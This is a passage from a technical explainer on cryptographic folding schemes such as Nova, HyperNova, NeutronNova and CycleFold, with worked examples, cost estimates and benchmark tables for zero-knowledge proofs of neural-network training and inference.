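A relaxed equation proves nothing if the prover can choose *E* freely, because any numbers satisfy it when *E* = *a·b* − *u·c*. For example, the false product 4 · 5 = 21 satisfies it with *u* = 1 and *E* = −1. Each new statement must therefore start with *u* = 1 and *E* = 0, and only folding may change these values.

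### Catching a false statement

Suppose the second statement is (4, 5, 21). The correct cross term is now 10 + 12 − 21 − 6 = −5. With *r* = 7, *c* is 153 and *E* is −35, so the right side is 8 · 153 − 35 = 1,189. The left side is still 1,140. The gap of 49 is *r*² times the original error of 1, and it remains when the cross term is computed correctly.

A cheater can send a different *T*. For any *T*, the left side minus the right side is

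*r*(−5 − *T*) − *r*²

With *T* = −12, this equals *r*(7 − *r*), which is zero only if *r* is 0 or 7. At *r* = 7 the error is −84, the right side becomes 1,224 − 84 = 1,140, and the false statement passes. At *r* = 0 the second statement drops out. So each choice of *T* lets the cheater pass at one value of *r* besides 0. If the cheater knew *r* first, it could send *T* = −5 − *r* and pass every time, so the prover must fix *T* before anyone knows *r*. In a 256-bit field, passing at two values of *r* gives the cheater a chance of about 1 in 2²⁵⁵.

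A real training step has millions of equations, and the prover uses the same *r* for all of them. If even one equation is false, the folded statement is false too, except at the one or two values of *r* for which that equation's folded version happens to hold.

Folding also preserves the knowledge property. An extractor receives *T* from the prover, answers with *r* = 7, then rewinds the prover and answers with *r* = 10 instead. The folded values of *a* are 30 and 42, so *a*₂ = 12/3 = 4 and *a*₁ = 30 − 28 = 2. The folded error contains *r*² as well as *r*, so the extractor needs a third value of *r* to recover *E*₁ and *E*₂.

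### The committed version

So far the verifier would have to see every value. In the full scheme it sees commitments. Let *W* be the private part of a step's values and *x* the public part, so that *Z* = (*W*, *x*, *u*). The relaxed system for all equations at once is

(*AZ*) ∘ (*BZ*) = *u·CZ* + *E*

where *E* is now a list with one error per equation. Each instance consists of Com(*E*), *u*, Com(*W*) and *x*, where Com stands for a commitment. The witness consists of *E*, *W* and the random numbers inside the two commitments. Pedersen commitments suit this purpose because the verifier can combine them without seeing the lists, and they need no trusted setup.

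Folding instance 2 into instance 1 takes four moves:

1. The prover computes *T* = *AZ*₁ ∘ *BZ*₂ + *AZ*₂ ∘ *BZ*₁ − *u*₁*CZ*₂ − *u*₂*CZ*₁ and sends Com(*T*).
2. The verifier replies with a random *r*.
3. Both compute the new instance:
   - Com(*E*) = Com(*E*₁) + *r*·Com(*T*) + *r*²·Com(*E*₂)
   - *u* = *u*₁ + *r·u*₂
   - Com(*W*) = Com(*W*₁) + *r*·Com(*W*₂)
   - *x* = *x*₁ + *r·x*₂
4. The prover alone computes the new witness, *E* = *E*₁ + *r·T* + *r*²*E*₂ and *W* = *W*₁ + *r·W*₂, and combines the random numbers inside the commitments in the same way.

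Com(*T*) fixes *T* before move 2, so the cheater from the example can't adapt *T* to *r*. The verifier handles a few numbers and curve points, no matter how many equations the step has. When instance 2 is new, *E*₂ is zero and the *r*² term disappears, so the verifier does only two point multiplications, one for Com(*T*) and one for Com(*W*₂).

In each step, the prover spends most of its time committing to two lists, *W*₂ and *T*, each about as long as the step's computation. It doesn't produce a SNARK or need the fast Fourier transforms that Halo's prover computes in every step.

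### What the circuit does in each step

With the Fiat-Shamir transform, the prover derives *r* by hashing both instances and Com(*T*). To check that the prover folded correctly, Nova puts the folding verifier's few operations into the next step's circuit, together with the step function *F*. Kothapalli and colleagues call the enlarged function *F*′.

Let *R*ᵢ be the running instance and *L*ᵢ the latest instance, which states that the previous run of *F*′ was correct. In every step after the first, *F*′

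1. checks that the public value in *L*ᵢ equals hash(*i*, *z*₀, *z*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ)
2. checks that *L*ᵢ is new, with *u* = 1 and a commitment to zero errors
3. folds *L*ᵢ into *R*ᵢ, which gives *R*ᵢ₊₁
4. runs the step function, *z*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*(*z*ᵢ, *ω*ᵢ)
5. outputs hash(*i* + 1, *z*₀, *z*ᵢ₊₁, *R*ᵢ₊₁)

Each hash also covers the verification key. In the first step there is nothing to fold, so *F*′ only runs *F* and outputs a hash that covers an empty running instance. The values in this instance are all zero, which satisfies every relaxed equation. After each step, the developer writes down the equations for that run of *F*′, and these become the latest instance for the next step.

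Folding is therefore always one step behind. For the one-weight model:

| Step | The formula turns | The circuit folds in | Running instance covers | Latest instance covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 into 2 | Nothing | Nothing | Step 1 |
| 2 | 2 into 4 | The statement for step 1 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
| 3 | 4 into 3.5 | The statement for step 2 | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 3 |

The next step needs *R*ᵢ₊₁, so *F*′ outputs a hash of it, which has the same small size in every step. If *F*′ instead listed the whole running instance among its public values, the next fold would have to combine those values with the public values of *R*ᵢ₊₁ itself, so an instance would have to fit inside its own public values. The developer supplies the actual *R*ᵢ as private input, and check 1 confirms that it matches the hash.

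Suppose the developer wants to continue from a stolen weight of 9 after the second step. Check 1 then requires a latest instance whose hash contains 9. The developer can write one down, but its equations are false, because the formula turns 2 into 4, not 9. *F*′ doesn't detect this and folds the false instance into the running instance. The running instance becomes false, and later folds almost certainly leave it false. The developer can't swap in an empty running instance, because the hash in the latest instance fixes which running instance must be used.

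Because *F*′ never establishes that any earlier step was correct, a verifier must check both the running instance and the latest one at the end.

### Two curves

Step 3 of the list multiplies elliptic-curve points whose coordinates lie outside the circuit's field. Kothapalli and Setty estimate in *CycleFold* that simulating the coordinate arithmetic would add a million or more multiplications to the circuit.

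Nova's implementation instead alternates between two curves, as many recursive systems do, so every step has two circuits. One runs *F* and folds the latest statement about the second circuit. The second circuit folds the latest statement about the first. Each can do its curve arithmetic directly, and the developer maintains two running instances. (The original implementation of this arrangement had a security flaw, which its developers have since fixed.)

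In 2022, Kothapalli and colleagues counted the equations that folding adds on each curve:

| Part of the verifier circuit | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| Two point multiplications | 12,362 | 12,362 |
| Deriving *r* | 1,431 | 1,434 |
| Hashing inputs and outputs | 2,300 | 2,306 |
| Arithmetic in the other field | 3,240 | 3,240 |
| Connecting the parts | 1,251 | 1,782 |
| Total | 20,584 | 21,124 |

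The point multiplications account for about 60% of the total. Some arithmetic in the other field remains even with two curves, but it takes only 3,240 equations.

CycleFold makes the second circuit much smaller. Kothapalli and Setty observe that a folding verifier needs the second curve only for its point multiplications, of which Nova has two, so hashing and ordinary arithmetic can stay on the first curve. For each point multiplication, the developer computes *S* = *P* + *r·Q* outside the circuit. A tiny circuit on the second curve, with about 1,000 to 1,500 multiplications, checks *S* and has *P*, *Q*, *r* and *S* as its public values. The main circuit compares *P*, *Q* and *r* with its own values, uses *S* without recomputing it, and folds the tiny circuit's statement into a separate small running instance. This fold also requires point multiplications, but they are on the second curve,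 whose coordinates lie in the main circuit's field.

The extra fold adds about 10,000 multiplications to the main circuit. The developer can put Nova's two point multiplications into one slightly larger helper circuit and fold once, or use the small helper twice and fold twice. CycleFold moves work from one curve to the other without reducing the total by much. In some pairs of curves, only one curve supports pairings, which allow polynomial commitments that are quick to check. Because CycleFold leaves almost no work on the other curve, the developer can later prove both running instances with one SNARK on the curve that supports pairings.

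### Final compression

After the last step, the developer holds the running instance, the latest instance and a witness for each. Kothapalli and colleagues define these four items as the IVC proof. An outsider could check the proof by recomputing the hash, confirming that the latest instance is new, and testing both witnesses against the equations and the commitments.

The uncompressed proof is awkward to send, though, because its witnesses are as long as a step. For a step of about a million equations, the proof is about 63 megabytes, roughly 7,400 times as long as a compressed proof of 8 to 9 kilobytes. It also hides nothing, so in training it reveals the last batch of examples, the weights and the gradients, which are all in the witness for the latest step.

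The developer therefore compresses the proof before publishing it. The developer folds the latest instance into the running one, so that one instance covers the whole run, and then makes a SNARK proving knowledge of a valid witness for the folded instance. The published file contains the SNARK, Com(*T*), and the two instances from before this last fold. The outsider checks the hash, repeats the fold on the short instances, and verifies the SNARK.

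An off-the-shelf SNARK would be a poor choice here because it would have to prove, among other things, that the witness matches Com(*W*). A Pedersen commitment to a million numbers takes a million point multiplications, each needing at least 2,304 equations, so the circuit would need at least 2.4 billion equations to prove a statement about one million equations. Kothapalli and colleagues instead adapt Spartan, an existing SNARK based on sumcheck, which can use the instance's commitments directly as polynomial commitments.

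The adapted Spartan turns all the equations into one sum that must be zero:

0 = Σ eq(*τ*, *j*) · [(*AZ*)(*j*) · (*BZ*)(*j*) − *u* · (*CZ*)(*j*) − *E*(*j*)]

Here *j* runs over the equations and *τ* is a random point. If any bracket is nonzero, the sum is almost certainly nonzero. For 2²⁰ equations, a sumcheck of 20 rounds reduces checking the sum to checking the values of *AZ*, *BZ*, *CZ* and *E* at one random point. The first three values are sums over the entries of *Z*, so three more sumchecks, run in parallel with the same challenges, reduce them to one value of *Z* and one value of each matrix. The developer then opens Com(*W*) and Com(*E*) at the required points. The matrices describe the public step function, so commitments to them can be part of the verification key.

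With Pedersen commitments, the compressed proof is short, but checking its opening still takes work proportional to the size of the step. In the 2022 measurements, checking the compressed proof took about twice as long as checking the uncompressed one. Kothapalli and colleagues also describe a variant with different commitments, whose verification time grows only with the logarithm of the step size.

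### Measured costs, then and now

The 2022 tests ran on a cloud machine with 16 cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. For a step of 2²⁰ equations, about a million, folding took roughly one microsecond per equation and compression took roughly 24 microseconds, so folding one step takes about a second and compressing the proof takes about 25 seconds. Smaller steps take longer per equation, because committing to one long list is more efficient than committing to several short ones.

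The code has changed since. The table sets the paper beside the documentation for the current library by Kothapalli and colleagues.

| | 2022 paper | Current library |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier circuit | About 20,000 equations on each curve | About 10,000 multiplications |
| Folding a step of 2²⁰ equations | 1 microsecond per equation | No figure published |
| Compression | 24 microseconds per equation | No figure published |
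| Compressed proof | 8 to 9 kilobytes | No figure published |
| Commitments | Pedersen | Pedersen, or two pairing-based types |
| Work to check a compressed proof | Grows with the step | Independent of the step in one variant |

The variant in the last row processes the step's circuit in advance. It can use pairing-based commitments, which require a trusted setup. The documentation recommends the parameters from a public ceremony with more than 80 participants, only one of whom needs to have been honest. The largest file from that ceremony covers 2²⁸ (about 268 million) equations and takes up 288 gigabytes, or about 16 after the developer removes everything these commitments don't need.

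The library also hides the witness in a different way, by folding the running instance with a random one before compression. This technique comes from the later scheme HyperNova. To make the random instance, the developer picks *W* and *u* at random and sets *E* to fit. This is easy to do, which is also why a relaxed equation proves nothing by itself. Adding a random multiple of this *W* masks every entry of the real *W*, and the folded instance is still valid only if the original was.

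A developer who wants to show progress during training can compress the proof at intervals. If compression takes 24 times as long as proving a step, compressing every *k* steps increases the total proving time by a fraction of 24/*k*.

| Steps between compressions | Extra proving time |
|---|---|
| 24 | 100% |
| 120 | 20% |
| 240 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.24% |

A footnote in the 2022 paper gives about 20% for 240 steps, but 24 divided by 240 is 10%. The 20% figure is correct for 120 steps. Either way, compression adds little to a long run, and the developer can put it off until somebody asks for a proof.

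### A recurrent network

Nova is a natural fit for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every position of a text. *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) folds these positions one by one. Like VeriDP, it is for several participants who train a shared model. Each participant proves how well its model scores on private test data. The proofs cover only inference, not the backward pass or weight update.

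The network is a GRU (gated recurrent unit) that reads 128 numbers at each position and carries forward a hidden state of 256. In Nova's terms, the hidden state is *z*ᵢ and the input at the next position is part of *ω*ᵢ. One position takes 118,062 equations. On a machine with a 16-core processor and an A100 GPU, computing the witness takes 0.44 seconds and folding takes 0.35, and there is a fixed cost of 8.6 seconds for preparing the keys. The total is

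8.6 + 0.79 · (number of positions) seconds

That makes 16.5 seconds for 10 positions, 59 seconds for 64 and about 210 seconds for 256. The proof is 1.4 kilobytes and takes 7.9 milliseconds to check. Memory stays at about 4.3 gigabytes regardless of the text's length, whereas a single circuit for the whole text would grow with every position. Taherpour and Wang put the practical limit of a single circuit at about 32 positions.

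The speed advantage is less clear. Taherpour and Wang describe the 16.5 seconds as 4.4 times faster than a conventional proof that takes 44 seconds, but 44 divided by 16.5 is about 2.7. The comparison is also uneven, because the 44 seconds cover a batch of ten test samples and the 16.5 seconds cover ten positions of one sequence.

The formula also omits final compression. An uncompressed proof for a step of this size would be several megabytes, so a 1.4-kilobyte proof must have been compressed. At Nova's 2022 rate, compression would add about 3 seconds, or more, since small steps are less efficient.

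A GRU with these dimensions performs 294,912 multiplications by weights at each position, but the circuit has only 65,536 equations for them. This may be because the weights are public in this system, and multiplying by a public constant needs no equation of its own in R1CS. In a proof of training, the weights are private and change in every iteration, so these multiplications would need their own equations.

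The timings agree reasonably well with Nova's. Folding 118,062 equations in 0.35 seconds takes about 3 microseconds each, compared with 1 microsecond each for steps nine times as large. A verifier circuit of 20,000 equations would be 17% the size of this step, so its size still matters here.

### One training iteration as plain R1CS

No published measurement shows Nova proving a full training iteration of a network as large as Kaizen's, but the amount of computation it would have to prove can be estimated by counting multiplications. *DietCNN* (2023), a paper on running image networks without multiplications, counts those in the standard VGG-11 layer by layer. A forward pass on one 32×32 colour image takes 152,769,536 multiplications. The backward pass adds two further products, so training on one image takes about three times as many multiplications, or about 7.3 billion for a batch of 16.

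The estimate assumes that Kaizen's test used images of the same size. The layers in *DietCNN* have 9.2 million weights, close to the 10.1 million that Liang and colleagues list for Kaizen's network, so the two versions of VGG-11 are at least similar.

Plain R1CS needs one equation for each product of two private numbers. The other parts of the iteration add fewer:

| Part of the iteration | Equations |
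|---|---|
| Matrix products and convolutions | 7.3 billion |
| Hashing old and new weights, seven packed together | 714 million |
| Bits for rounding the new weights | 160 million |
| Bits for ReLU, with 32 for each value and each gradient | 155 million |
| Nova's verifier circuits, both curves | 42,000 |

The total is about 8.4 billion equations. At one microsecond each, folding one iteration would take 2.3 hours. This estimate extrapolates from steps 8,000 times smaller and assumes a machine with enough memory. A list with one 256-bit number per equation takes about 270 gigabytes. The running *W* and *E* alone would fill 540 gigabytes, and the prover also needs the new witness, *T* and the commitment key. The machine in the 2022 tests had 64 gigabytes.

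Compression at the end would take more than two days. Checking the result would also be slow with Pedersen commitments. At the speed of Nova's code for 64-bit numbers, the outsider would need about 14 minutes to check an opening for 8.4 billion entries. The pairing-based commitments would avoid this, but the largest ceremony file is about 30 times too small.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* implies a generic baseline of almost 16 hours per iteration. According to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), the generic systems behind this baseline include Fractal, Halo and Nova. The baseline is roughly seven times the estimate of 2.3 hours, but that estimate uses Nova's rate on 16 cores. On a single core, the same work could take up to 37 hours, so the estimate is plausible but imprecise.

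Kaizen is far faster than either. Liang and colleagues list 882 seconds for it to prove an iteration and 218 seconds to commit, so folding the plain equations would take about eight or nine times as long, ignoring differences between the machines. The gap comes from the training arithmetic, because sumcheck proves a matrix product without an equation for each multiplication, whereas in plain R1CS those multiplications make up almost 90% of the circuit.

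Nova's small verifier circuit, its best-known advantage, hardly matters at this scale. The two circuits together take 0.04 seconds of the 2.3 hours, or 0.0005%. Kothapalli and colleagues report that Halo's circuit is over 7 times as large as Nova's, and that one built on a SNARK without a trusted setup is over 100 times as large. Even the SNARK-based circuit, with over 2 million equations, would be about 0.02% of the iteration. Those circuits grow with the size of the step, but far too slowly to become a significant share of the work. Splitting the iteration into 8,000 steps of a million equations each would raise Nova's overhead to about 4%, before counting the work of passing values between the steps.

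Folding does save time per equation. If the developer compressed the proof after every iteration, each iteration would take 25 times as long as with folding alone. But this saving is of limited use when one iteration of a small image network needs 8.4 billion equations. For proofs of training, the burden is the size of each step, and reducing it means folding something more compact than a list of multiplications.

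## Folding sumcheck claims, uneven steps and small numbers

Nova suits training badly for three reasons. Its R1CS format needs a separate equation for every product of two private numbers, so one iteration of a small image network takes about 8.4 billion equations. Nova also needs the same equations in every step, although a convolution and a weight update have little in common. Finally, it gains little when weights and activations are small, as they often are at 8 or 16 bits. In every step the prover commits to a cross term *T*, which mixes the new values with a running instance full of random 256-bit numbers, so the entries of *T* are full-size too. Newer folding schemes ease all three problems, although they were not designed for training.

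### Equations with more than one product

Kothapalli and Setty, in *HyperNova*, fold a more flexible format called CCS (customizable constraint system). An R1CS equation sets one product equal to one value. A CCS equation sets a whole sum of products equal to zero, and each product can have several factors:

*k*₁ · (*M*₁*z* ∘ *M*₂*z* ∘ …) + *k*₂ · (…) + … = 0

The matrices *M* pick values out of the list *z*, and the *k* are constants. R1CS is the special case *Az* ∘ *Bz* − *Cz* = 0.

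When an equation can multiply more factors together, *y* = *x*⁵ takes one equation instead of three (for *x*², *x*⁴ and *x*⁵). Nova's method can handle such equations, but folding a product of five factors leaves four cross terms instead of one, and the prover has to commit to all of them. Kothapalli and Setty give the example of MinRoot, a deliberately slow function whose rounds each take one equation of degree five or three R1CS equations. Sangria, which extends Nova to high-degree equations, needs five point multiplications per round to commit, and plain Nova needs six, so the compact format saves only one multiplication per round while the cross terms remain.

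Training involves long sums of products but few fifth powers. When two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices are multiplied, each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products. CCS can put the whole sum into one equation, so the prover doesn't commit to the partial products as it would with R1CS. But the prover still has to redo all 69 billion multiplications in the finite field, and the verifier circuit has to process more than 8,000 separate values for an equation with 4,096 products. The sumcheck for matrix products avoids both problems, so it would be better to fold those sumchecks directly.

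### HyperNova stops sumcheck early

Nova's final compression combines all equations into one sum, and a first sumcheck reduces that sum to claims about the values of a few lists at one random point. Further sumchecks and openings then check these claims. HyperNova runs only the first sumcheck in each step and folds the resulting claims.

Take a step with two equations, 2 · 3 = 6 and 4 · 5 = 20. The left factors (2, 4) give the polynomial *a*(*X*) = 2 + 2*X*, the right factors give *b*(*X*) = 3 + 2*X*, and the results give *c*(*X*) = 6 + 14*X*. With random weights from eq(2, *X*) = 3*X* − 1, the prover has to show that

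(3*X* − 1) · [*a*(*X*) · *b*(*X*) − *c*(*X*)]

adds up to zero over *X* = 0 and *X* = 1. After one round with the challenge 5, the prover states that *a*(5) = 12, *b*(5) = 13 and *c*(5) = 76. The verifier checks that 14 · (12 · 13 − 76) = 1,120 matches the round polynomial at 5, and leaves the three values themselves unchecked.

A second step, with 1 · 3 = 3 and 2 · 2 = 4, leaves the values 6, −2 and 8 at the same point. The prover can now fold the two steps with a random factor, say 7:

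| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Folded list | Value at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left factors | (2, 4) | (1, 2) | (9, 18) | 12 + 7 · 6 = 54 |
| Right factors | (3, 5) | (3, 2) | (24, 19) | 13 + 7 · (−2) = −1 |
| Results | (6, 20) | (3, 4) | (27, 48) | 76 + 7 · 8 = 132 |

The folded lists don't satisfy the original equations, since 9 · 24 is 216, not 27, but they don't need to, because the running instance contains only claims that certain lists have certain values at 5. Such claims can be added without a cross term.

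In practice the running claims concern an older point, say 3. Since *a*(3) is also a sum, eq(3,0) · *a*(0) + eq(3,1) · *a*(1), the prover can multiply the running claims by random factors and add them to the new step's sum. One sumcheck then reduces the old and new claims to claims at the same new point. Kothapalli and Setty call the running instance "linearized" because its claims contain no products of private values.

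The prover makes one commitment per step, to the new witness, whatever the degree of the equations. The verifier circuit does one point multiplication instead of Nova's two, but it also has to check the sumcheck. For 2²⁰ equations, the sumcheck has 20 rounds with one hash each, which adds about 5,000 equations to the verifier circuit at 250 per Poseidon hash.

### NeutronNova needs a single round

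*NeutronNova* (Kothapalli and Setty, 2024) removes nearly all of these rounds. Its SumFold building block treats the choice between two statements as one extra variable and runs sumcheck over that variable only, leaving the sum inside each statement unproved until the end.

For example, the product of the weights [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the inputs [[5, 6], [7, 8]] had the value 100 = 5 · 8 + 6 · 10 at the random point (2, 3). Suppose a later iteration multiplies the weights [[−1, 0], [4, 6]] by the inputs [[1, 0], [2, 1]]. The claim for this product at the same point is −30 = 9 · (−2) + 12 · (−1).

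Simple addition fails here just as it does for R1CS, so SumFold instead draws a line between the two statements. It assigns *b* = 0 to the first and *b* = 1 to the second, so the lists become (5 + 4*b*, 6 + 6*b*) and (8 − 10*b*, 10 − 11*b*). Their products add up to

*S*(*b*) = 100 − 24*b* − 106*b*²

which is 100 at *b* = 0 and −30 at *b* = 1. The fold then works as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random number, say 3, and eq turns it into the weights −2 and 3. The combined claim is −2 · 100 + 3 · (−30) = −290.
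2. The prover sends *Q*(*b*) = (5*b* − 2) · *S*(*b*). Its values at 0 and 1 are −200 and −90, which add up to −290.
3. The verifier picks *b* = 2. There *Q* is −2,976 and the weight 5*b* − 2 is 8, so the folded claim is −2,976/8 = −372.
4. Both sides combine the old commitments with the factors 1 − 2 = −1 and 2. The folded lists are (13, 18) and (−12, −12), and their products do add up to −372.

Without the random weights in move 1, a developer could claim 101 and −31, two false values with the correct total. The weights change the combined claim to −295, which no longer matches.

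To fold a step's equations, Kothapalli and Setty first write them as a zero-check, the claim that a polynomial is zero at every position in a list. For R1CS, the polynomial is *a·b* − *c*. Random weights turn the zero-check into a sum, as in HyperNova, and SumFold merges that sum with the running one. The weights change from step to step, so the scheme must fold them along with the witness. Kothapalli and Setty also reduce lookup arguments to zero-checks, so the same scheme can fold the tables for activation functions.

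NeutronNova folds *n* statements in log₂ *n* rounds, so eight statements take three. The prover's work grows in proportion to *n*. For a single fold, the verifier circuit does three group scalar multiplications and a fixed number of hashes, however many equations the step has. HyperNova's circuit does only one multiplication but far more hashes. Kothapalli and Setty rate NeutronNova's overhead as lower, but both circuits are tiny compared with a training iteration that has billions of equations.

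The prover's speed matters much more. NeutronNova folds a SHA-256 circuit with 2²⁰ constraints in 91 milliseconds, about ten times faster than Nova. SHA-256 is a favourable test because it works on individual bits, which are quick to commit to, while Nova must still commit to a full-size *T*. A circuit full of 16-bit activations would probably gain less. The documentation of the Nova library, *nova-snark 0.75.0*, also describes its NeutronNova implementation as experimental.

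### What each method merges

People use "folding" loosely for several operations, which differ in how much the prover has proved before it merges anything.

| Method | What it merges | Work done in each step | Work left for the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive SNARK | Whole proofs, by checking one inside the next | A complete proof | None |
| Halo, Kaizen | Claims about committed polynomials | A proof without its most expensive check | One opening or one long check |
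| Nova | Statements, as relaxed equations | Two commitments, no proof | A proof of one folded statement |
| HyperNova | Evaluation claims from the first sumcheck | One commitment and one full sumcheck | A proof of the remaining values |
| NeutronNova | Statements, as sums | Commitments and one sumcheck round | A proof of one folded sum |

The distinction affects how a developer could reuse existing work. Sumcheck proofs of training already end in evaluation claims, so Kaizen can merge those claims without changing how it proves the arithmetic. Nova and NeutronNova fold earlier, which spares the prover most of each step's proof, but the developer must express every iteration as equations or sums of the same form.

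### A circuit for each kind of layer

Layers rarely have the same form. In the standard VGG-11 for 32×32 images, the last layer takes 5,120 multiplications per image and the largest convolutions take 37.7 million each. All nine layers together take 153 million. If a developer makes each layer a step and uses the same nine-layer circuit for every step, each step requires proving 153 million multiplications, and a forward pass requires 1.37 billion. Eight-ninths of that work is for layers that the current step doesn't use. *Folding Schemes* lists such universal circuits among the common reasons for poor performance.

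HyperNova supports several step functions by keeping a separate running instance for each. In every step the circuit

1. reads which function produced the latest instance
2. folds that instance into the running instance for the same function, and leaves the others unchanged
3. runs the current function and determines which one comes next
4. outputs a hash that covers the new state, all the running instances and the choice of function

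With this form of non-uniform IVC, the forward pass of VGG-11 returns to 153 million multiplications per image. Eight functions are enough for the forward pass, because two of the convolutions have identical dimensions and can share one. The backward pass and the weight update need their own functions.

Kothapalli and Setty describe this as "a la carte", but it applies only to time, not memory. The developer has to keep a running witness for every function, and the final proof must cover all of these witnesses, which together are about as long as the witness of a universal circuit. Splitting an iteration into layers also creates more links to prove, because the backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and the developer has to prove that each step received the right ones.

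### Merging short proofs in parallel

*ZKTorch* takes a different route for inference, meaning the use of a trained model. The short proofs it merges, one for each basic operation, consist of a few elliptic-curve points each, and the verifier checks them with pairings. Earlier folding schemes could merge such proofs only by writing the pairings as equations, which takes a great many of them. Beal and Fisch, in *Mira*, fold the curve points directly. A pairing check tests a product of hidden numbers, for example *f·h* = *g*, and Mira relaxes it in the same way as Nova relaxes an R1CS equation:

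*f·h* = *μ·g* + *e*

A new proof has *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0. The points are short stand-ins for long lists, so the accumulator is also short, whereas Nova's running instance comes with a witness as long as the step.

Beal and Fisch report 5.8 times faster proving and 9.7 times less memory for combining Groth16 proofs, a common type of pairing-based SNARK, not for neural networks. For neural networks, they had to redesign the check for matrix products because the degree of the verifier's equations in the version they started from grows with the size of the matrix, so folding would produce an enormous number of cross terms.

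Mira adds one new proof at a time to the accumulator, so a thousand proofs take a thousand merges in a row. ZKTorch treats a new proof as just another accumulator. Any two accumulators can then merge, and a thousand proofs take ten rounds of merging in pairs. ZKTorch's tests compare the two approaches on a server with 64 threads and 4 terabytes of memory:

| Model | Proving time, one after another | Proving time, in parallel | Speedup |
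|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 8,663 s | 1,398 s | 6.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5,976 s | 2,646 s | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 12,313 s | 6,271 s | 2.0 |
| RNN-T | 35.6 s | 19.4 s | 1.8 |
| BERT | 1,118 s | 880 s | 1.3 |

The often-quoted sixfold gain is therefore the best case. The inputs were also only two tokens for GPT-J and one for LLaMA-2-7B. Checking the LLaMA proof took 100 seconds.

Moving this design to training would be difficult. ZKTorch's fastest protocol for matrix products prepares the weight matrix in advance, which helps only if the weights stay fixed. Training changes them in every iteration, so the developer would need the slower general protocol, except for the frozen part of a model during add-on fine-tuning. Also, only 13 of ZKTorch's 20 basic operations can be accumulated, and division, which Adam performs once for every weight, is not among them.

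### No folded training run so far

No published system appears to fold a full training iteration of a deep network with HyperNova, NeutronNova or a similar scheme. A November 2026 survey by Xia and colleagues credits only one system, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, with folding the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for a whole run. But that system trains only a small add-on, and it merges finished proofs through recursive aggregation. Its prover takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for texts of 2,048 tokens, using two to four GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. Without a stated model size, these timings are hard to compare with those of other systems.

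Kaizen and SUMMER cover full iterations but join them by recursive composition. *zkRNN* (Zarinjouei, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines sumcheck with recursion over the positions of a text, but only for inference. Its proofs stay at about 18 kilobytes for up to 256 positions and take under 10 seconds to check.

SumFold suggests how a folded training proof might work. The developer would commit to the matrices of many iterations, derive one random point for all of them, and fold the resulting claims for products of the same shape. This would avoid the 7.3 billion multiplication equations per iteration that make plain Nova slow. Somebody would still have to combine this folding with the activation functions, the weight update and the links between iterations, and measure the result.

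### Paying by the bit

With fewer equations to prove, commitments take up a larger share of the prover's time. A Pedersen commitment to the numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on is the sum

*w*₁*G*₁ + *w*₂*G*₂ + …

where the *G* are public curve points. If every *w* is a single bit, the prover either adds the point or leaves it out. For longer numbers, fast methods cut each one into digits of several bits and do roughly one point addition per digit. The time therefore depends on how long the numbers actually are, even though the field has room for 256 bits. Setty's benchmarks in *Folding Schemes* show the effect for 2²⁰ numbers:

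| Length of each number | Nova's code | The halo2curves library |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 8.66 ms | 226.72 ms |
| 10 bits | 15.73 ms | 249.75 ms |
| 16 bits | 34.76 ms | 370.24 ms |
| 32 bits | 52.37 ms | 417.82 ms |
| 64 bits | 98.53 ms | 282.60 ms |

Nova's code is 11 times slower for 64-bit numbers than for single bits. The halo2curves library, which is optimized for arbitrary large numbers, is 26 times slower than Nova's code for single bits. It also takes longer for 16-bit numbers than for 64-bit ones. A developer who picks the wrong library loses most of the benefit of quantizing the model.

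These timings help explain NeutronNova's lead in the SHA-256 test. Committing to a witness of a million bits takes about 9 milliseconds, but committing to a cross term of the same length takes at least 99, and more if its entries have 256 bits. With 16-bit values, the cross term still accounts for at least three quarters of the commitment time. HyperNova and NeutronNova have no cross term, so their provers benefit fully from small values.

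Small numbers can also change which proof technique is best. For a network with 10 million weights, committing to the 160 million remainder bits takes 1.3 seconds at the speed in the table. With a lookup, committing to the 10 million remainders takes 0.33 seconds, but the accompanying full-size fractions take at least another 0.94 seconds at the 64-bit rate, and nearly 4 seconds if the time keeps growing with bit length. Splitting the remainders into bits may therefore be faster than using a lookup.

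In the field, a negative gradient such as −4 becomes *p* − 4, which is a full-size number. The code has to detect this and subtract 4*G* instead of adding (*p* − 4)*G*. Otherwise, the prover has to do a full-size scalar multiplication for about half of all gradients.

### Why folded lists grow in lattice schemes

Elliptic-curve commitments need a field of about 256 bits even for small data, and a large quantum computer could break them. Lattice-based commitments avoid the large field and plausibly resist quantum attacks, but folding them creates a new problem.

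To make an Ajtai commitment, the prover multiplies its private list by a public random matrix and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. With the modulus 101 and the one-row matrix (10, 37, 60), the list (1, 0, 1) has the commitment 10 + 60 = 70, and (0, 1, 1) has the commitment 37 + 60 = 97. The verifier can combine these as it would Pedersen commitments. If it adds 3 times the second to the first, it gets 70 + 3 · 97 = 361, which leaves the remainder 58. This is the commitment to (1, 0, 1) + 3 · (0, 1, 1) = (1, 3, 4).

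The commitment is binding only for lists with small entries. The list (7, 0, 0) also has the commitment 70, so a prover who may use any numbers can swap one list for another. If only 0 and 1 are allowed, all eight lists in this example have different commitments. Real schemes use much larger matrices and moduli, for which cryptographers believe nobody can find two lists with small entries and the same commitment.

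Folding makes the entries larger. The example began with entries of at most 1 and produced a 4 after one fold. If the random factor came from the whole field, as in Nova, a single fold could produce entries of any size, so lattice schemes choose factors from a small set. The entries still grow as more steps are folded in. The security argument adds to the growth, because the extractor recovers an earlier list by subtracting two folded lists and dividing by the difference between their random factors. Division in a field can turn a small number into a large one. For example, 1 divided by 3 is 34 modulo 101.

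LatticeFold, an early scheme of this type, controls the growth by splitting lists into digits. The folded list from the example becomes

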